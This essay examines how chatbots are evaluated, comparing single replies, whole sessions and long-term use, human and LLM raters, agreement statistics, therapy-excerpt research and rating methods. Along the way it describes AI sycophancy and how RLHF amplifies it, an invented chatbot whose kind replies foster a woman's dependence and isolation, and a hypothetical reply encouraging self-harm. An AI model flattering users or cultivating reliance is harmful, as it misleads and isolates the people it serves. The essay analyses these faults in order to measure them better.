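# Judging Conversational AI from Short Excerpts, Whole Sessions and Long-Term Use

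## Turns, sessions and relationships as units of judgement

Developers, academics and regulators who evaluate chatbots such as ChatGPT have to decide how much of the chatbot's writing to judge at once. The smallest unit is the turn, which is one message from the user or the chatbot. A session is one continuous conversation. Many people also return to the same chatbot day after day, so that their sessions add up to something like a relationship. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) cite reviews in which most of the safety tests examined single replies to prompts that researchers had prepared, though they add that practice is changing fast.

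The choice of unit can affect the judgement, as an invented case shows. A woman asks a chatbot every evening for a month whether she should leave her partner. The replies are kind, acknowledge that the decision is hard, set out both sides, and sometimes suggest that she talk to a friend. In the first week she does. In the second she starts checking with the chatbot before answering her partner's texts. By the fourth she has stopped ringing her sister and is no nearer a decision than when she began. A reader who saw any one of the replies would find nothing wrong with it.

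Developers are familiar with this question. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) uses "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" as its example of something ChatGPT should not answer outright. The chatbot should ask questions and help the user weigh pros and cons. That rule is sensible, but it applies to individual replies, and every reply in the invented month complies with it.

Suppose the chatbot writes twenty messages an evening, or 600 over the month. An excerpt evaluation shows a rater one turn or a few consecutive turns without the rest of the conversation, such as a single reply from the ninth evening. In a full-session evaluation, the rater reads or takes part in one whole evening's conversation and then judges it. This rater can notice that the conversation returned to the same point three times, but cannot know that it did so the night before as well. A longitudinal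 evaluation measures the same users repeatedly over days, weeks or months. A researcher might ask the woman on days 1, 15 and 30 how often she sees friends and how able she feels to decide things alone. Only the longitudinal design has much chance of detecting her dependence, and even then the researcher needs a comparison group before blaming the chatbot, since people in failing relationships may withdraw from their friends anyway.

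A rater can read more of a conversation than they judge. Someone who chats with a bot and rates each reply as it arrives is judging single turns, but with the whole conversation so far in mind. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, distinguish this from grading one reply to a fixed dialogue, where nobody holds a live conversation. Adding a few turns to a test doesn't make it longitudinal. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of social behaviour in chatbots, uses conversations of at most five turns, too few to observe attachment or dependence developing.

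### Who judges, and in what form

A participant rating comes from the person who had the conversation, and an observer rating comes from someone who only reads it. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, treat this as one of three independent choices. The other two are whether to judge the final output or the whole process that led to it, and whether to ask about quality, such as accuracy and fluency, or preference, such as enjoyment. Quality and preference differ even for an observer, who may dislike a kind of story and still think it well written. Of the eight possible combinations, standard benchmarks use only a third party's judgement of an output's quality. Lee and colleagues recorded 1,015 interactions between people and four language models of the GPT-3 generation, over five tasks from crosswords to small talk. They found that models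 that did better without a user in the loop did not always do better with one.

A participant knows what she wanted and how tiresome a long answer felt, which an observer has to guess. But she may also have grown fond of the chatbot by the end, which is a reason to want an observer. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) examines in detail 33 dialogues in which the user's and the observer's satisfaction ratings differed by two points or more. The main reason was that users and observers had different amounts of patience with long replies. Observers also missed some replies that users had found rude or out of date. Observers matched users better when rating turns than when rating sessions, so they may be at a greater disadvantage when judging larger units.

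Some researchers try to close the gap by instruction. For *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), three outsiders rated each dialogue as if they were the user, and the average of the three became the "objective" score, beside the "subjective" one from the person who had taken part. ("Objective" is a generous word for three other people's opinions.)

Participants and outside observers don't always rate conversations differently. *Ouvia* (2026), a study of conversations through speech translation, compares 1,358 assessments by people who rated their own recorded conversations with 380 by replacements who rated conversations they had taken no part in. After adjustment for translation quality and several other factors, the two groups' usability scores differed by 0.009, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = .873). An outsider can probably judge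 whether a translation was usable more easily than whether someone felt understood. Similar averages also don't show that a participant and an observer would agree about any particular conversation.

A rater can score one reply or conversation alone, typically from 1 to 5, or make a pairwise comparison and choose the better of two. Smith and colleagues favour pairs on the grounds that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at placing one on an absolute scale. They add that raters' standards drift, and that the first chatbot a rater meets affects the scores for the next. In their own study, single-chatbot scores depended heavily on the day they were collected. However, pairwise comparison requires comparing every new chatbot with the old ones. It also shows only which reply is better, not whether either is acceptable. If both candidate replies on the ninth evening would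 deepen the woman's reliance on the chatbot, the rater still chooses one of them. Smith and colleagues tried five methods on the same four chatbots and found that none was best for every purpose.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Whichever form the evaluator picks, two raters will sometimes disagree, and the plain percentage of agreement is a poor guide to how often they see the same thing. Take sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's interests. Two raters read 100 replies and each marks five as sycophantic, but only one reply is on both lists. They agree on that one and on the 91 that neither marked, so they agree on 92% of replies. That sounds excellent. Yet two people who each marked five replies at random would agree about 90.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905), because most replies would escape both of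 them. Kappa measures how far the raters got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.16$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

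Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) give a contrasting example in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*. Two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal and agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so chance agreement is only 52% and kappa is 0.69. Raw agreement is lower than in the sycophancy example, but kappa is more than four times as high because abnormal traces are common in this set, while sycophantic replies are rare in the other. When a fault is rare, most of the total agreement is about its absence, so Vanbelle and colleagues suggest looking separately at agreement on the positive cases. For the two sycophancy raters that figure is 20%, since they flagged an average of five replies each and only one in common. Many of the faults that worry people in chatbots are rare per reply, so "over 90% agreement" on them means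 very little on its own.

### Language models as judges and as users

Human users and judges are slow and expensive, so evaluators now often replace one or both with language models. An LLM judge grades another model's replies against written criteria. A simulated user plays the user's part, which makes long conversations cheap to produce. Companies commonly have simulated customers talk to each candidate chatbot, use an LLM judge to score the transcripts, and advance the chatbot with the higher score. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) puts the cost at a few cents per transcript.

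LLM judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, though human agreement is sometimes low. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), human observers read 175 pairs of dialogues, two observers to a pair, and either said which system the user would find more satisfying or chose "about the same". They agreed with two LLM judges in 59.0% of ratings on average (kappa 0.337) and with each other 47.4% of the time (kappa 0.189). Much of that difference may come from ties. The observers chose "about the same" in 22% of their ratings, while the two judges did so for 0.6% and 7.4% of the pairs, and observers who call ties on different pairs will often disagree for that reason alone. When both judges picked the same answer and the observer named a winner, the observer agreed with the judges 83.2% of the time (kappa 0.663). So the judges are usable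 when one dialogue is clearly better, although both they and the observers were guessing at someone else's satisfaction.

Simulated users have performed less well. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in a 165-task customer-service test that normally uses simulated ones, and compared them with 31 simulators. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to real users, people scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, and they changed course when the chatbot made a mistake, where a person would have complained. They also graded more generously than people did, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the interactions higher by 18% of the scale.

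The choice of simulator also affects the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user, and that simulated users were a worse substitute for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English than for others. Simulation has done better at ranking assistants. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites work on maths tutoring and document writing in which simulators with detailed user profiles ranked assistants in nearly the same order as people did. Simulation may therefore be enough for an evaluator who only wants to know which of two chatbots is the better tutor. Simulating a month of use is harder, because a simulated user can write thirty evenings of messages but has no real relationships, such as regular calls with a sister, that the chatbot could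 affect.

### How ratings become training

Developers also use ratings to change the chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes giving the model a prompt, rating its responses, and adjusting the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. Human raters can't score every response, so developers commonly collect a limited number of pairwise comparisons and train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how this kind of training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can amplify a bias among raters. In the standard version, the preference model gives each reply a number $r$ such that the probability of a rater choosing reply A over reply B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. If raters choose a flattering reply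 over a candid one 60% of the time, the flattering reply's number is about 0.41 higher. Idealised training multiplies the probability of every reply by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation. If the two replies were the only options and started out equally likely, the chatbot would flatter 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 88% of the time at $\beta = 5$. In this analysis, the training creates no bias of its own, and it has little flattery to amplify in a model that hardly ever flatters to begin with. But raters do seem to favour agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing comparisons in which replies that matched the user's views were more likely to win. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that a comparison records which reply the rater preferred but not why. The preference model can therefore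 learn this bias without anyone noticing.

### Replies, conversations and effects

Evaluators use words like "helpful" to describe at least three things: the quality of a reply, the quality of a conversation, and the effect on the user's life. A good score on one is weaker evidence about the others than it seems.

The quality of a conversation can differ from the average quality of its replies, because some faults, such as repetition and contradiction, exist only between turns. Early one evening the chatbot tells the woman that she sounds ready to leave, and an hour later that she sounds committed to staying, each time responding warmly to what she has just written. A rater who scored the turns separately might give both full marks, even though the conversation was useless as advice. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish compositional harms, which build up from individually benign replies, from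 emergent harms, where the bad behaviour starts only after several turns. Psychologists have also long found that people give first and last impressions more weight than the middle, and that last impressions count especially when people judge immediately afterwards.

A chatbot can also do well on most turns and still fail the session when every step has to be right. If a medical interview has ten required steps and the chatbot performs each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes all ten correctly in only about 60% of interviews. *All Required, In Order* (2026) makes a similar criticism of clinical chatbots, arguing that success on individual turns rarely adds up to an encounter that meets its requirements.

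Sometimes, though, averaging the scores of individual replies works well. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), an LLM judge scored each chatbot reply in a set of mental-health conversations, seeing only the preceding user message, and the averages closely tracked the scores for whole conversations. This could be because the faults were mostly visible in single replies, or because bad replies clustered in bad conversations. The study acknowledges that this method cannot detect a reply that is harmless by itself but harmful given what the user said twenty minutes earlier.

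The effect on the user is even harder to judge, because it may leave no trace in the text. In customer service, the outcome can be checked against a record, such as whether an airline's database contains the new booking. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people read 150 transcripts of conversations between chatbots and simulated customers. Of the conversations the readers rated satisfying, 57.5% had failed the customer's task. The failure rate in the whole sample was almost the same, at 57.3%, so a satisfying rating gave no indication of whether the chatbot had completed the task. Among the transcripts from a group of deliberately impaired chatbots, the one that readers rated highest broke off in the middle of the task. Access to the evidence helped an LLM judge, which was given the customer's goal and the chatbot's actions in the database and told to check whether the problem was resolved.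 In a larger set of conversations, 40.2% had failed overall, but only 20.0% of those the LLM judge accepted had failed.

There is no database for the woman in the example. She never tells the chatbot that she has stopped ringing her sister, so a careful observer who read all 600 replies in order would not find out. Conversely, thirty evenings of anxious questions might look like dependence but end with her making a decision she is glad of. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a reader can establish that a reply is empathetic, or even manipulative, but only a measurement of the person can establish that it changed what they felt or did. Once experiments with people have linked a pattern in the text to an effect, however, they allow testers to look for the pattern alone as a surrogate measure, meaning a quantity measured early and used in place of a later outcome.

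The shortcut depends on the experiments having been done first. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, as opposed to whether the user liked the answer at the time, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. In the same post the company said it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them, and the woman's daily visits would count as such a sign.

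## Judging a therapy session from a few minutes of it

Clinical psychologists had to choose between excerpts and whole conversations long before anyone evaluated chatbots. Supervisors and researchers score recordings to learn how well a therapist works, but scoring is slow. *Rate My Therapist*, which describes an automatic scorer of counsellors' empathy, cites one estimate that 20 minutes of recording takes 85 minutes of human work, including training, and another that it takes up to two hours. Psychologists have therefore scored excerpts since the 1960s, and they have often checked whether the scores were meaningful.

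The best-known check is Ambady and Rosenthal's (1992) meta-analysis, *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences*. It combined 44 studies in which untrained people rated someone's behaviour after seeing, hearing or reading a "thin slice" of it, lasting at most five minutes. Researchers then compared the ratings with a separate fact or an expert's verdict, such as whether the person was lying, whether a patient was depressed, or how supervisors rated a therapist. Because some studies shared participants, there were 38 independent results. All were positive, with an average correlation of 0.39 (0.41 for clinical outcomes). If half of a group of patients did well and half did badly, and raters sorted them into two equal halves, a correlation of 0.39 would mean sorting about 70% of them correctly, against 50% by guessing. That's impressive for untrained raters,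 but it wouldn't be enough to decide whether a particular therapist should keep practising.

Longer slices did not predict reliably better. The average correlation was 0.33 for clips under half a minute and 0.45 for clips of four to five minutes, but it did not rise steadily with length, and the trend was not statistically significant. Murphy and Hall (2021), in *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, a review of later work, object that the short and long clips came from different studies. One study used 25 seconds of television newsreaders and another used four and a half minutes of teachers, so the clips differed in much more than length. Researchers who cut several lengths from the same recordings have since found a modest effect of length. Across five such studies and 33 outcomes, two-minute slices predicted nearly as well as the full five minutes, and one-minute slices predicted somewhat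 worse.

### Segments compared with whole sessions

Someone evaluating a chatbot often wants to know whether an excerpt's score matches the score a person would give after reading the whole conversation. Therapy researchers have come close to testing this.

*Assessment of adherence and competence in cognitive therapy* (Weck, Bohn and colleagues, 2011) compared four raters' judgements of segments with judgements of entire sessions. The raters scored adherence (whether the therapist did what the treatment prescribes) and competence (how well the therapist did it). For the middle sections of 34 sessions, they agreed well on the overall scores. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for numerical scores on which 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for adherence and 0.71 for competence. The same scores correlated with the outcome of therapy at 0.55 and 0.45, and entire sessions gave comparable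 results. These findings strongly support rating segments to save time, but the study was small. With 34 sessions, an observed correlation of 0.55 is compatible with a true value from about 0.26 to 0.75.

The raters scored particular skills less reliably from segments than from the entire session, and a scoring manual suggests why. In *Assessment of Core CBT Skills (ACCS) User Manual*, Muse, McManus and colleagues (2014) list 22 items for a session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), including whether the therapist set a feasible agenda, reviewed the patient's homework, planned the next homework and managed the time. Therapists tend to do the first two near the start and to plan homework near the end. A rater who hears only the middle has little evidence for scoring any of these, and cannot tell whether the therapist later ran out of time. Muse and colleagues tell assessors to score nothing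 until they have heard the whole session. They also warn of the halo effect, in which a general impression of the therapist influences every separate score. General impressions form quickly, which may partly explain why segments work so well for overall scores.

Excerpts work better for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out the client's own reasons to change. Much of the scoring is counting things that happen throughout a session, such as open questions and "reflections", in which the counsellor restates what the client has said. Caperton, Atkins and Imel (2018) cut random slices from sessions averaging 28 minutes and looked for the shortest slice that could stand in for the whole session. Murphy and Hall report their answer as about eight minutes, while *Assessing fidelity to family-based treatment* reports it as about nine, or a third of the session. At that length,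 scores from the slice agreed with scores from the whole session nearly as well as two raters of the whole session agreed with each other.

Other researchers arrived at similar lengths. In *Coding interactions in Motivational Interviewing with computer-software*, Klonek, Quera and Kauffeld (2015) studied interviewers who talked with clients about saving energy and concluded that ten minutes gave accurate estimates for the session. According to Murphy and Hall, the estimates were accurate for five of the seven behaviours counted. They also review a study of 20- to 30-minute counselling sessions in which the researchers settled on six two-minute slices.

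These excerpts are long compared with a single chatbot reply. If the chatbot in the earlier example writes twenty messages an evening, a third of a session is six or seven consecutive replies, with the woman's messages in between. A rater who sees only one reply sees 5% of the chatbot's messages from that evening.

*How much of a psychotherapy session must be viewed to judge* (Lewin and Berman, 2021) reports the least encouraging result. Observers rated 48 therapists on empathy, the alliance between therapist and client, and other interpersonal qualities after watching one, five or fifteen minutes of a session, or all of it. Ratings of the segments generally correlated only modestly with ratings of the full session. Longer segments did not consistently correlate better, except on alliance, and confident observers came no closer to the full-session ratings. An earlier thesis with the same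 design, *How Much of a Therapy Session Must be Viewed to Judge* (Lewin, 2019), concludes that observers could rate brief segments reliably, but that those ratings did not predict the ratings of longer ones.

This doesn't strictly contradict Weck and colleagues, whose main comparisons concerned agreement among raters and correlation with outcomes. Two scores can each correlate at about 0.5 with a patient's recovery and hardly at all with each other. There is also no fixed threshold for a good enough correlation. Murphy and Hall describe a dissertation on medical visits in which 90-second slices correlated with the full visit at between 0.33 and 0.49. Its author concluded that slices were not comparable to full visits, while Murphy and Hall count the same figures as modest support. Correlations of that size help somewhat in comparing large groups of conversations but very little in judging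 a single one.

### What more excerpts buy

An evaluator who distrusts one excerpt can average several. Suppose that two excerpts from the same session have scores that correlate at $r$ across many sessions. Then $r$ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between sessions, and $1-r$ is the share that depends on which excerpt the rater happened to get. Averaging $k$ excerpts leaves the first share alone and divides the second by $k$, so the reliability of the average is

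$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910. Murphy and Hall recommend it for deciding how many excerpts to take. With $r = 0.3$, two excerpts give a reliability of 0.46, six give 0.72, and 21 give 0.90. The formula assumes that the excerpts are interchangeable, which is roughly true of random draws from the session but not of an opening and a farewell.

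Reliability in this sense means that a fresh set of excerpts would produce about the same scores. The scores may still measure the wrong thing. If the quality the excerpts share correlates at $c$ with what the evaluator wants to know, the average of $k$ excerpts correlates with it at $c\sqrt{R_k}$. If $c = 0.4$, one excerpt correlates with the target at 0.22 and six at 0.34, and the correlation cannot exceed 0.4 however many excerpts are used. Adding raters has the same limitation. In Lewin's study, extra observers of the same minute would have made its average score steadier without making that minute any more like the rest of the session.

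The distinction matters especially for chatbots, because developers can collect ratings in bulk. Even if $r$ were only 0.05, a thousand excerpts would give a reliability of 0.98. Almost no random error would remain, so more ratings of the same kind could not fix whatever is still wrong. A developer could have all 600 replies in the example rated separately and establish with little doubt that the chatbot is warm.

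### Whether chatbot conversations meet the conditions

Excerpts work best for behaviour that is frequent and steady. Murphy and Hall report that people who nod or hold someone's gaze a lot in one minute tend to do so in the next, but how long they speak in one slice did not predict how long they speak in another. They also cite a study of mothers playing with their deaf children, in which three-minute slices would have led the researchers to considerably different conclusions from those based on the full 18 minutes.

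A chatbot's tone, verbosity and formatting probably meet this condition, since one model writes every reply. That would fit the mental-health audit described earlier, where scoring replies one at a time worked well. But much of the evidence for thin slices comes from faces, bodies and voices, which a text chatbot lacks. In the 1992 meta-analysis, ratings based on the face and body had an average correlation of 0.54 with the outcome, compared with 0.26 for ratings based on transcripts, although the differences between channels were not statistically significant. In *Behavioral stability across time and situations*, Weisbuch, Slepian and colleagues found that medical students' nonverbal behaviour was consistent between their first and third years, but their verbal behaviour was not. Murphy and Hall knew of only one study that varied the length of written excerpts. Its readers judged students'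 personalities from parts or all of a two-page personal narrative. More text helped with three of the five traits, but readers judged neuroticism worse from the complete narrative than from the shorter portions.

An excerpt also has to include a situation in which the behaviour being judged could occur. The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2014) includes a scale for how well a counsellor handles "sustain talk", the client's arguments against changing. A counsellor can score highly on it in a session where the client never makes such an argument. Chatbot ratings can go wrong in the same way, since a reply to a user who is right about everything doesn't test for sycophancy. Small samples can also miss rare faults. If one of 600 replies has a fault, a random sample of six will miss it 99 times in 100.

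It also matters which part of the session the excerpt comes from. Klonek and colleagues found that five-minute slices taken after the first five minutes represented the session best, and Murphy and Hall cite other work that advises against using the very beginning. A chatbot test that stops after five turns, as EUDAIMONIA does, covers only the beginning of a conversation.

How much training raters need depends on what they are rating. Ambady and Rosenthal's judges had none, but their impressions were pooled, with a median of 37 judges per study. The chatbot studies described earlier had only two or three observers per conversation. Counting specific techniques takes more preparation. Klonek and colleagues trained two student observers with a graded series of exercises, partly because a reflection and a closed question may differ only in the speaker's intonation at the end. By analogy, almost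 anyone can say whether a chatbot sounds friendly, but judging whether it handled a suicidal user properly requires knowing what proper handling is.

Finally, most of these studies used the excerpt to represent one session, which is only part of a course of treatment. *Generalizability and Decision Studies of a Treatment Adherence Instrument* used 543 recordings from 52 young patients with anxiety and estimated that a reliable study of adherence needs at least ten sessions per patient, assuming two coders and twelve patients per therapist. Muse and colleagues leave goal setting and relapse prevention out of their scale because most sessions contain neither.

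It is also uncertain how closely session scores relate to patients' outcomes. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, observers who heard one session gave therapists an average of 2.13 per item for adherence. Therapists gave themselves 2.70 for the complete treatment, and patients gave them 3.37. Patients and therapists agreed no better than chance, even though both had been present for the whole treatment. According to HCPLive's report on the same research, *Study Finds No Link Between Therapist CBT Skill and Patient Outcomes*, therapists' rated skill was unrelated to how their patients did, whereas Weck and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.45. A tester can probably judge whether one evening's conversation was kind by reading a third of it. But the woman's month with the chatbot is closer to a course of treatment, and even a complete, carefully scored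 session is a small sample of that.

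## Five rating methods tried on the same four chatbots

In the therapy studies, people mostly did the same task whether they heard an excerpt or the whole session. Chatbot evaluators who switch from rating replies to rating conversations often change other things too, such as whether the rater takes part in the conversation. Smith and colleagues, mainly at Facebook AI Research, found in 2022 that such choices could determine the result.

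The four chatbots were closely related. The main one, BlenderBot 3B, had 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Its developers trained it first on Reddit discussions and then, in a second stage called fine-tuning, on dialogues collected for the purpose. They also set a minimum reply length of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Each of the other three differed from it in one respect: one had no minimum length, one had only 90 million parameters, and one had not been fine-tuned. All four are weak by the standards of 2026, but human raters have changed less than chatbots have.

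A paid online worker played a character described in two sentences, opened with a fixed "Hi!", and chatted until each side had written six messages. The five methods gave raters different things to judge:

- Reply pairs: after each message, the worker saw one candidate reply from each of two chatbots and chose the better. The chosen reply then became part of the conversation.
- Conversation pairs: a worker who had not taken part read two finished conversations side by side and chose the better speaker.
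- Self-chat pairs: the same, except that each chatbot had been talking to itself.
- Single replies: the worker chatted with one chatbot and marked each reply as passing or not.
- Single conversations: the same worker scored that chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end.

The questions concerned preference (which reply or speaker the worker would prefer in a long conversation), humanness and interestingness. To put everything on one scale, Smith and colleagues turned the single ratings into win rates, by drawing ratings of two chatbots at random and counting how often BlenderBot 3B had the higher one. Its win rates were:

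| Rival | Question | Reply pairs | Conversation pairs | Self-chat pairs | Single replies | Single conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | Preference | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| | Humanness | 79% | 77% | 83% | 52% | 59% |
| | Interestingness | 84% | 85% | 73% | 60% | 65% |
| Smaller | Preference | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| | Humanness | 54% | 61% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
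| | Interestingness | 55% | 59% | 57% | 55% | 64% |
| Not fine-tuned | Preference | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |
| | Humanness | 93% | 54% | 61% | 62% | 73% |
| | Interestingness | 85% | 59% | 64% | 60% | 70% |

### Where the methods disagreed

The methods' results differed most on fine-tuning. Workers preferred the fine-tuned chatbot on humanness in 93% of conversations when they compared replies, but in only 54%, close to chance, when they compared whole conversations. Both methods took almost the same amount of paid work. For each question about each pair of chatbots, comparing replies took 5.73 hours on average and comparing conversations took 6.03. A developer who used only one method would have concluded either that fine-tuning made the chatbot seem much more human or that it made little difference.

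Smith and colleagues suggest that the chatbot without fine-tuning often wrote replies that made little sense in context. Someone chatting with it notices this at once, while someone reading another person's conversation may miss it. Workers who chose the fine-tuned chatbot often used words like "follows", "responds" and "contradicts" in their written reasons, which fits this explanation.

Participants judged the reply pairs and observers judged the conversation pairs, so the two methods differ in both who rates and how much they rate. The scores for single conversations help separate these effects because they also came from participants. On humanness, the fine-tuned chatbot scored 73% by this method, about halfway between the 54% and 93% from the two pairwise methods. Taking part in the conversation may therefore explain some of the gap, and seeing two replies side by side may explain some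 of the rest.

For minimum length, the choice that mattered was between pairs and single ratings. The pairwise methods gave 73% to 85% and the single ones 52% to 65%. A difference in length is obvious when two texts sit side by side, and most workers seem to have liked the longer one. (Those who chose the shorter replies praised them as "simple" and "direct", and wrote shorter explanations themselves.)

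On preference, BlenderBot 3B's win rate against the smaller version was 49% when raters compared pairs of replies and 56% when they compared pairs of conversations. Smith and colleagues reason that subtle differences emerge more clearly over a whole conversation. That may be true, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The reply comparisons averaged 231 ratings, or about 39 conversations, and a win rate based on 39 conversations has a standard error of about eight percentage points. The seven-point difference could therefore be chance, although chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 93% and 54%.

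Rating reply pairs could also hide faults. The winning reply always went into the conversation, so neither chatbot held a conversation of its own. This makes it hard to catch a chatbot repeating itself, because another chatbot wrote half of the earlier messages.

### How turn votes become a verdict

People disagree a good deal about individual replies. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of them (average kappa 0.33). Combining votes cancels some of this noise, but evaluators can combine them in several ways. If a chatbot wins $x$ turns of a conversation and its rival wins $y$, its score for that conversation can be

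$$\frac{x^p}{x^p + y^p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the linear score, which is the share of turns won. With $p = 2$ it is the squared score. As $p$ grows without limit, it becomes winner-takes-all, which gives full credit for the conversation to the chatbot that won more turns. Four wins and two losses score 67% under the linear rule, 80% under the squared rule and 100% under winner-takes-all.

Winner-takes-all scoring makes a small, steady lead look large. A chatbot that has a 60% chance of winning each turn, independently of the other turns, wins most of five turns 68% of the time. The 93% for humanness uses this scoring and leaves out the first reply. Smith and colleagues made both choices because those choices separated the chatbots best. The conversation pairs did not have this advantage. The plain share over all six turns was still 81%, so most of the gap between 93% and 54% remains either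 way.

The counting rule can change the winner. Suppose a chatbot wins all five turns in 40% of conversations and two of the five in the rest. It wins 64% of the turns but only 40% of the conversations. Something similar happened on a small scale in the size comparison, where BlenderBot 3B scored 52% on preference by the linear rule and 49% by winner-takes-all. Winner-takes-all is also less steady because it treats 3–2 and 5–0 as the same result. When Smith and colleagues divided the size comparison into blocks of 45 minutes' work, the winner-takes-all rate had a standard deviation of 24 points across blocks, compared with 8 for the linear rate.

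None of these rules is much use for catching a single disastrous reply. A chatbot that writes the better reply five times and encourages self-harm the sixth time scores 83%, 96% or 100%, depending on the rule.

### Openings and endings

BlenderBot 3B's win rates tended to rise after the first reply or two. On humanness, it beat the chatbot without fine-tuning 69% of the time on the first reply, 73% on the second and 90% on the third, and stayed at 84% or above after that. Opening replies are mostly greetings and pleasantries, which give a rater little to judge and can be misleading. On preference, BlenderBot 3B beat the smaller BlenderBot on only 26% of first replies, apparently because it was less likely to say "hi" back.

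When workers rated single replies on preference, first replies alone showed no difference between BlenderBot 3B and the chatbot without fine-tuning. Workers passed 67% of first replies from each. By the sixth reply, they passed 70% of BlenderBot 3B's replies and 46% of the other chatbot's.

Workers' final scores seemed to reflect the later replies more than the earlier ones. Smith and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted each final score from the same worker's marks for the six replies, and the later replies generally had larger coefficients. They suggest a recency bias, in which workers remember the latest replies best. Alternatively, a worker may judge the sixth reply in light of the previous five, so its mark already includes some of the worker's opinion of the whole conversation.

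Some evaluators now deliberately give later replies more weight. Shil and Samui (2026), in *SKG-Eval*, object that a plain average is too lenient towards conversations that get worse. Their formula gives each turn about 10.5% more weight than the one before, then adds a bonus or penalty for the trend. Six replies that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 have a mean of 0.65 in any order, but the formula gives them 0.47 in this order and 0.83 in reverse. This might be a good way to predict how a user feels at the end, but it is less obviously a good measure of what the conversation was worth, since a user who got excellent advice in the first reply can still use it even if the rest was chatter.

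Order does seem to affect how satisfied people are with more recent assistants. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, studied about 2,100 conversations that participants had rated at the end. They measured the timing of each conversation and how far it moved between topics, rather than the content of the replies. Given two conversations with different ratings, a model trained on these measurements picked the more satisfying one 68% of the time. An LLM judge that read the transcripts was right 70% of the time, and combining the two raised accuracy to 80%. One pattern linked to dissatisfaction was a good first response followed by abrupt changes of subject. An average of turn scores would miss this pattern because it ignores order.

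### Reply scores, conversation scores and specific faults

Before 2022, evaluators had little evidence on how closely ratings of single replies agree with ratings of whole conversations. In *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020) cite earlier work that found a correlation of 0.6 between the two. They used this figure to support their choice of ChatEval, a platform on which workers choose the better next reply to a fixed dialogue. They concede that this method is further from real conversation, but argue that it can establish a difference between chatbots with far less data. A correlation of 0.6 means that ratings of replies account for 36% of the variation in ratings of conversations. That may be enough to rank ten quite different systems, as they did, but the two kinds of rating could easily disagree about similar ones.

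*Predictive Engagement* (2019) reports that the simple mean of utterance scores tracked conversation scores better than the other combinations tried. But few researchers could check results like these. *What Went Wrong?* (2021) lists only two public datasets that rate both utterances and whole conversations, and it questions the quality of the utterance ratings in one of them.

Part of the difficulty may be that words like "human" and "interesting" are vague. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) asked observers about specific behaviour instead. Under their method, ABC-Eval, observers check each chatbot reply for 16 behaviours, such as contradicting something the chatbot said earlier, ignoring the user or showing a lack of empathy. After passing a short training course, the observers labelled 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, averaging 30 messages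 each. Observers also rated the same conversations in three conventional ways: scoring each reply, scoring the whole conversation, and comparing conversations in pairs.

Observers agreed better about most of the specific behaviours than about the broader ratings, and the behaviours also better explained the scores that students had given their own conversations. With 32 conversations per chatbot, counts of self-contradictions significantly distinguished five of the six pairs of chatbots. Ratings of "consistency" distinguished two pairs, whether observers scored replies or whole conversations, and pairwise comparison distinguished one. These results support judging turn by turn, provided that the judge has the rest of the conversation. However, labelling the behaviours took about 15 minutes per conversation, compared with three for scoring it as a whole, and Finch and colleagues still recommend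 scoring whole conversations to measure overall quality.

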